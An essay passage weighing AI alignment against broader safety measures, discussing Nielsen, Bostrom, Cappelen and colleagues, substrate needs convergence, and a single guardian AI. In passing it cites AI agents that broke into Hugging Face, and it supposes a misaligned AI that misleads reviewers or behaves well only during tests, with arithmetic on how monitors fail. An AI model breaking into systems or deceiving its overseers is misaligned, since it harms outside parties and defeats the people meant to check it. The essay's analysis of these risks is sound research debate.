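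The main remedies in Bostrom's paper also fit misuse better. They are policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction, and world governance strong enough to restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a device that sends sound and video to computers that look for suspicious activity. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world economic output if it cost $140 per person per year. But such surveillance could not detect the danger in a physics experiment that the physicists themselves believed to be safe. World governance would be more useful here, because it could let every laboratory slow down without fear of being overtaken.

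### Safe matches

In a 2025 essay, Nielsen argues that people deal with fire by changing the world around it, through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than by making matches "safe" or "aligned". He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fires. He thinks an aligned AI released into an unprepared world would be like a safe match in a town built of straw.

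But people have made matches and lighters safer. Safety matches light only when struck on a special strip, and the United States has required most cigarette lighters to be child-resistant since 1994. These measures prevent fires that nobody meant to start but don't stop an arsonist, which suggests that alignment, too, might do more against accidents than against misuse.

Nielsen's broader point that safety depends on surroundings still holds. A match that is safe in a kitchen is dangerous in a room full of gas, and a match can't be designed to detect the gas. An AI could at least try to find out whether its surroundings make an action dangerous, but in unexplored physics it might have no way to do so without running an experiment that could itself cause a catastrophe.

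Nielsen divides safety into the kind that companies supply because customers demand it and the kind that markets neglect. Airlines make flying safe because a crash costs them a lot of money. Markets provide too little safety when the harm appears late or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and air pollution. Nielsen puts nearly all technical alignment research in the first group and advises people to work on the second, for example through new institutions, defences or a pause in AI development.

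By that same test, part of alignment belongs in the second group. Customers quickly notice a rude chatbot, but they may not notice when an AI gets their work done by damaging someone else's property. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, harmed an outside company. Customers would find it even harder to see that an AI was willing to take a tiny risk with everyone's lives. Companies might therefore do plenty of research on making AI agreeable and too little on preventing rare, severe side effects.

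### Chalk for a doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, and she would then fall from a height that could kill her. It would be kinder to refuse, so that she falls now and breaks a few bones.

In the same way, they argue, safety measures could let an AI become more powerful before it fails. Their argument has four premises:

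- An AI will eventually fail, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the power that AI can be expected to have at that point.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

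A small calculation shows that the reasoning can work. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and that the damage a failure would do grows by 50% a year. If the chance of failure is *p* in every year, the expected damage from the first failure is

*p* / (1 − 1.5(1 − *p*)).

This is 1.5 units when *p* is 60%. If safety measures lower *p* to 40%, it rises to 4 units, because the failure tends to come later.

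The result changes if safety keeps improving. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%, so the first premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can become. If the yearly chance stopped falling at 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 years would still be 63%. They also argue that safety requires precision and destruction doesn't, and that even if the two stay evenly matched on average, safety will sometimes fall behind.

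These are good reasons to doubt that AI can ever be perfectly safe, but weaker reasons to want an early disaster, because a failure after 1,000 good years is much better than the same failure next year. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of reply but think it is a gamble to assume that the benefits of AI would outweigh a final catastrophe.

Climbing is also a poor comparison for what happens after a failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the bottom, but developers whose AI caused a disaster would still have the AI, the computers and the knowledge of how to build a better one. An early failure would therefore protect people from a larger disaster only if it persuaded developers to stop or to proceed more carefully.

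In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that it overlooks the main safety measure sought by campaigners such as Yudkowsky, which is to stop building more powerful AI. Another found the argument excellent and admitted that it applied to his own alignment proposals, but noted that companies were rushing ahead even without a promising method of alignment. They may therefore continue whether or not anyone gives them one.

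The argument is most persuasive for safety measures that make people trust an AI more than they should. If ordinary caution kept an AI's first few thousand experiments harmless, its operators might let it try ones that no theory or natural event had shown to be safe, and one of those could cause a catastrophe.

### Side effects that change the AI itself

An AI could also start out aligned and not stay that way. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of a theory called substrate needs convergence, disputes the common assumption that a powerful enough AI will get whatever it intends. According to the theory, the AI's side effects would change the AI, and these changes would slowly push it towards conditions in which people can't live.

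The substrate is the physical material that a mind runs on. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so they have a constant reason to keep the Earth habitable. Machines need electricity, metals and cooling. The many parts of a large AI system would learn different things in different places, and some would happen to change in ways that helped them last, spread or gather more of what machines need. These parts would become more common even if nobody, including the AI, wanted that. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through the same process.

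Supporters of the theory compare it with the history of the plough. Ploughing gave farmers the extra food they wanted, but it also led to crowded settlements, larger wars and rulers who controlled the surplus. These changed what people wanted to invent next. An engineer can keep a machine working exactly as designed and still not control effects of that kind.

An aligned AI would try to notice such changes and correct them. The theory's key premise is that succeeding would take more control than any system could ever have. Nobody has proved this premise, which is much stronger than the uncontroversial claim that no AI will predict everything.

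Engineers can often make errors very rare by combining checks. Suppose that each of several independent monitors wrongly approves a harmful change 1% of the time, and that a majority has to approve it. Three monitors would let through about 1 in 3,000 harmful changes, and five would let through about 1 in 100,000. Adding monitors helps far less if they all tend to miss the same harmful changes. Computers can also copy a program exactly, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. But an AI that keeps learning also keeps changing, even if every copy starts out identical.

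One defender of the theory cites a mathematical result that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, such as being aligned. But developers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can choose to build one that is easy to check, like the proof checkers that came with proofs of their own correctness. It is much harder to specify what to prove about an AI that acts in the world than about a proof checker.

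The harm might take centuries, and an aligned AI that expected to drift could help people for 20 years and then switch itself off. People without AI also change their surroundings in ways that change their own motives, sometimes for the worse. Supporters of the theory therefore have to show that an aligned AI would make the long-run danger greater than it would otherwise be, and they haven't yet done so. The theory does give a good reason to keep checking an AI's objective after it has passed its first tests.

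### The case for putting alignment first

Alignment affects almost every other safeguard. Suppose five safeguards, such as outside reviewers and gradual testing, each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned and clever enough to defeat all of them, by misleading the reviewers or behaving well only during tests. The chance that all five fail is then about 5%, almost entirely because of misalignment.

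When the calculated risk of a catastrophe is very low, most of the actual risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind the calculation is flawed. A laboratory that already has five excellent safeguards could therefore reduce its risk more by aligning its AI better than by adding a sixth.

An aligned AI would also be an active safeguard. It would look for dangers its operators hadn't thought of, tell them about odd readings that a less honest system might leave out, and stop when they asked. A single agent that wanted to protect Hugging Face could have ended the attack early by messaging a person.

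People will increasingly need AI to build the defences that Nielsen wants. These include wearable devices that would detect new infections and respond at once, and ways to screen DNA orders without revealing what honest customers are making. If AI designs and runs these systems, their safety depends on whether the AI is trying to protect people. Nielsen recognises that using AI for defence probably also strengthens the companies he wants to weaken.

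Alignment would matter even if there were no dangerous technologies left to discover. The machine in Minsky's story destroys the world with ordinary computers, and a misaligned AI in control of power stations and factories could deprive people of food and water without discovering anything. Nielsen treats a rogue AI as one example of a dangerous technology. In his postscript, he concedes that this was a simplification, because the first superintelligence will probably be very expensive, whereas the dangers that worry him most are cheap and easy to produce.

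In the same postscript he says that he doesn't want uncontrolled superintelligences, and that making AI safe probably requires aligned ones. He objects to treating control as sufficient. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that he recommended the book but made this his main criticism. The two sides therefore agree on more than the title of his essay suggests, and disagree mostly about where additional researchers and money should go.

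The case for alignment also depends on people being able to achieve it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people can, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with people's. If they are right, relying on alignment is a bad plan, no matter how much it would help if people achieved it.

### Whether there is anything to find

Nielsen's argument would be much weaker if nature contained no overwhelming dangers that are cheap to unleash. He calls this possibility the Friendly World Hypothesis and says he assumed it for most of his life.

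Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet where the assumption would be a fatal mistake. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. One day a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns so hot that it takes oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the sand. Until then, every observation would have supported the view that nothing on the planet could burn.

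The example also shows why survival so far is limited evidence. Natural processes produce combinations at random, and billions of years are only long enough to produce a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A chemist who understands the subject can deliberately make a combination that chance would almost never produce. The smooth wave of a thousand Higgs bosons is also an arrangement that would almost never arise by chance.

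None of this shows that our world contains such a danger. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen attributes the disagreement to people's training. He says physicists and chemists have seen how much can lie hidden in ordinary matter, while economists, for example, have little feeling for it. He adds that arguments rarely settle the question, because any route to disaster that a person can describe in detail didn't take a superintelligence to find, and people who think they know of one have good reason not to publish it.

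A few dangers might be impossible to defend against. Nielsen's example is a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. The only protection would be to avoid the branch of science that led to it. Kent wants people to make the major discoveries in physics before AI does, but such a recipe would be just as deadly if a person found it first.

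### Whether foresight keeps up with power

Alignment protects people from an accident only if the AI foresees it. One reply to Nielsen is that developers could align a superintelligence to a rule such as "don't develop technologies faster than human institutions can handle them". The superintelligence would then have to recognise in advance which technologies those institutions couldn't yet handle.

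History gives some support to this hope. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, more than five years before anyone recognised that uranium nuclei could split. Scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had made it. A superintelligence should be better at such predictions than these scientists were.

But people remember the warnings that proved right. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". The inventors of leaded petrol and of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer meant to help people, but the harm became clear only after the products had spread worldwide.

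An AI that gets better at inventing things will probably get better at predicting their effects too, since both depend on understanding how the world works. But its predictions may improve more slowly, because a prediction of safety has to cover everything the invention might affect, while the invention itself only has to work once, in conditions its designer chooses. Developers also can't score safety predictions quickly in training.

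A better-aligned AI would search harder for dangers and delay an experiment until it had finished searching, but this would help only if there were signs of the danger to find.

### Protection from other people's AI

It takes only one laboratory to cause an accident that destroys the world. Suppose that 20 laboratories can each run a dangerous experiment, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If alignment made 19 of them always refuse, the last one would still leave a 10% chance of disaster.

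Bostrom makes a similar point about people who want to cause harm. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and the number could fall anywhere within a very wide range. If that range spans four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of dangerous people would prevent disaster in only about 7.5% of cases, because halving is a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Bostrom's estimate is 5% or 10%. If misaligned AI systems are dangerous in the same way, aligning half of them would reduce the risk only slightly.

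Nielsen concludes that every superintelligence would have to be aligned, forever. Some of his critics argue instead that alignment has to come first because it is the only lasting solution. In their view, defensive technology and better institutions are imperfect and can only delay a catastrophe, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently, perhaps by preventing anyone from building a dangerous rival.

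An AI strong enough to stop every dangerous project would be one way out of the semi-anarchic condition that Bostrom describes, but it raises the same worries as a world government. It could overrule any existing state, and states would resist it. If one country or company built it, it might protect that group's interests rather than everyone's. Its designers could limit it to giving advice, or to acting only against threats to human survival. But advice would not stop a laboratory that ignored it, and letting the AI intervene would require people to trust its judgement about what counts as a threat.

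The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a version of this objection with Nielsen, arguing that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and one that companies would pay for anyway. He added that alignment work has probably made such an outcome less likely, even while speeding progress towards it, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated". This answer seems too quick, because the motives of an AI with that much power would matter more than almost anything else about it, and it would be risky to leave them to whatever customers happened to pay for.

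A single guardian would be most useful against dangers it understood. It could stop a reckless laboratory from repeating an experiment the guardian knew to be deadly, and end the race that pushes careful laboratories to hurry. But everyone would then depend on the guardian's model of the world. With 20 laboratories, one might notice a flaw in another's theory and object before the experiment. A guardian that explored new physics itself would need rivals who were free to tell it that it was wrong, and the willingness to wait while they checked.
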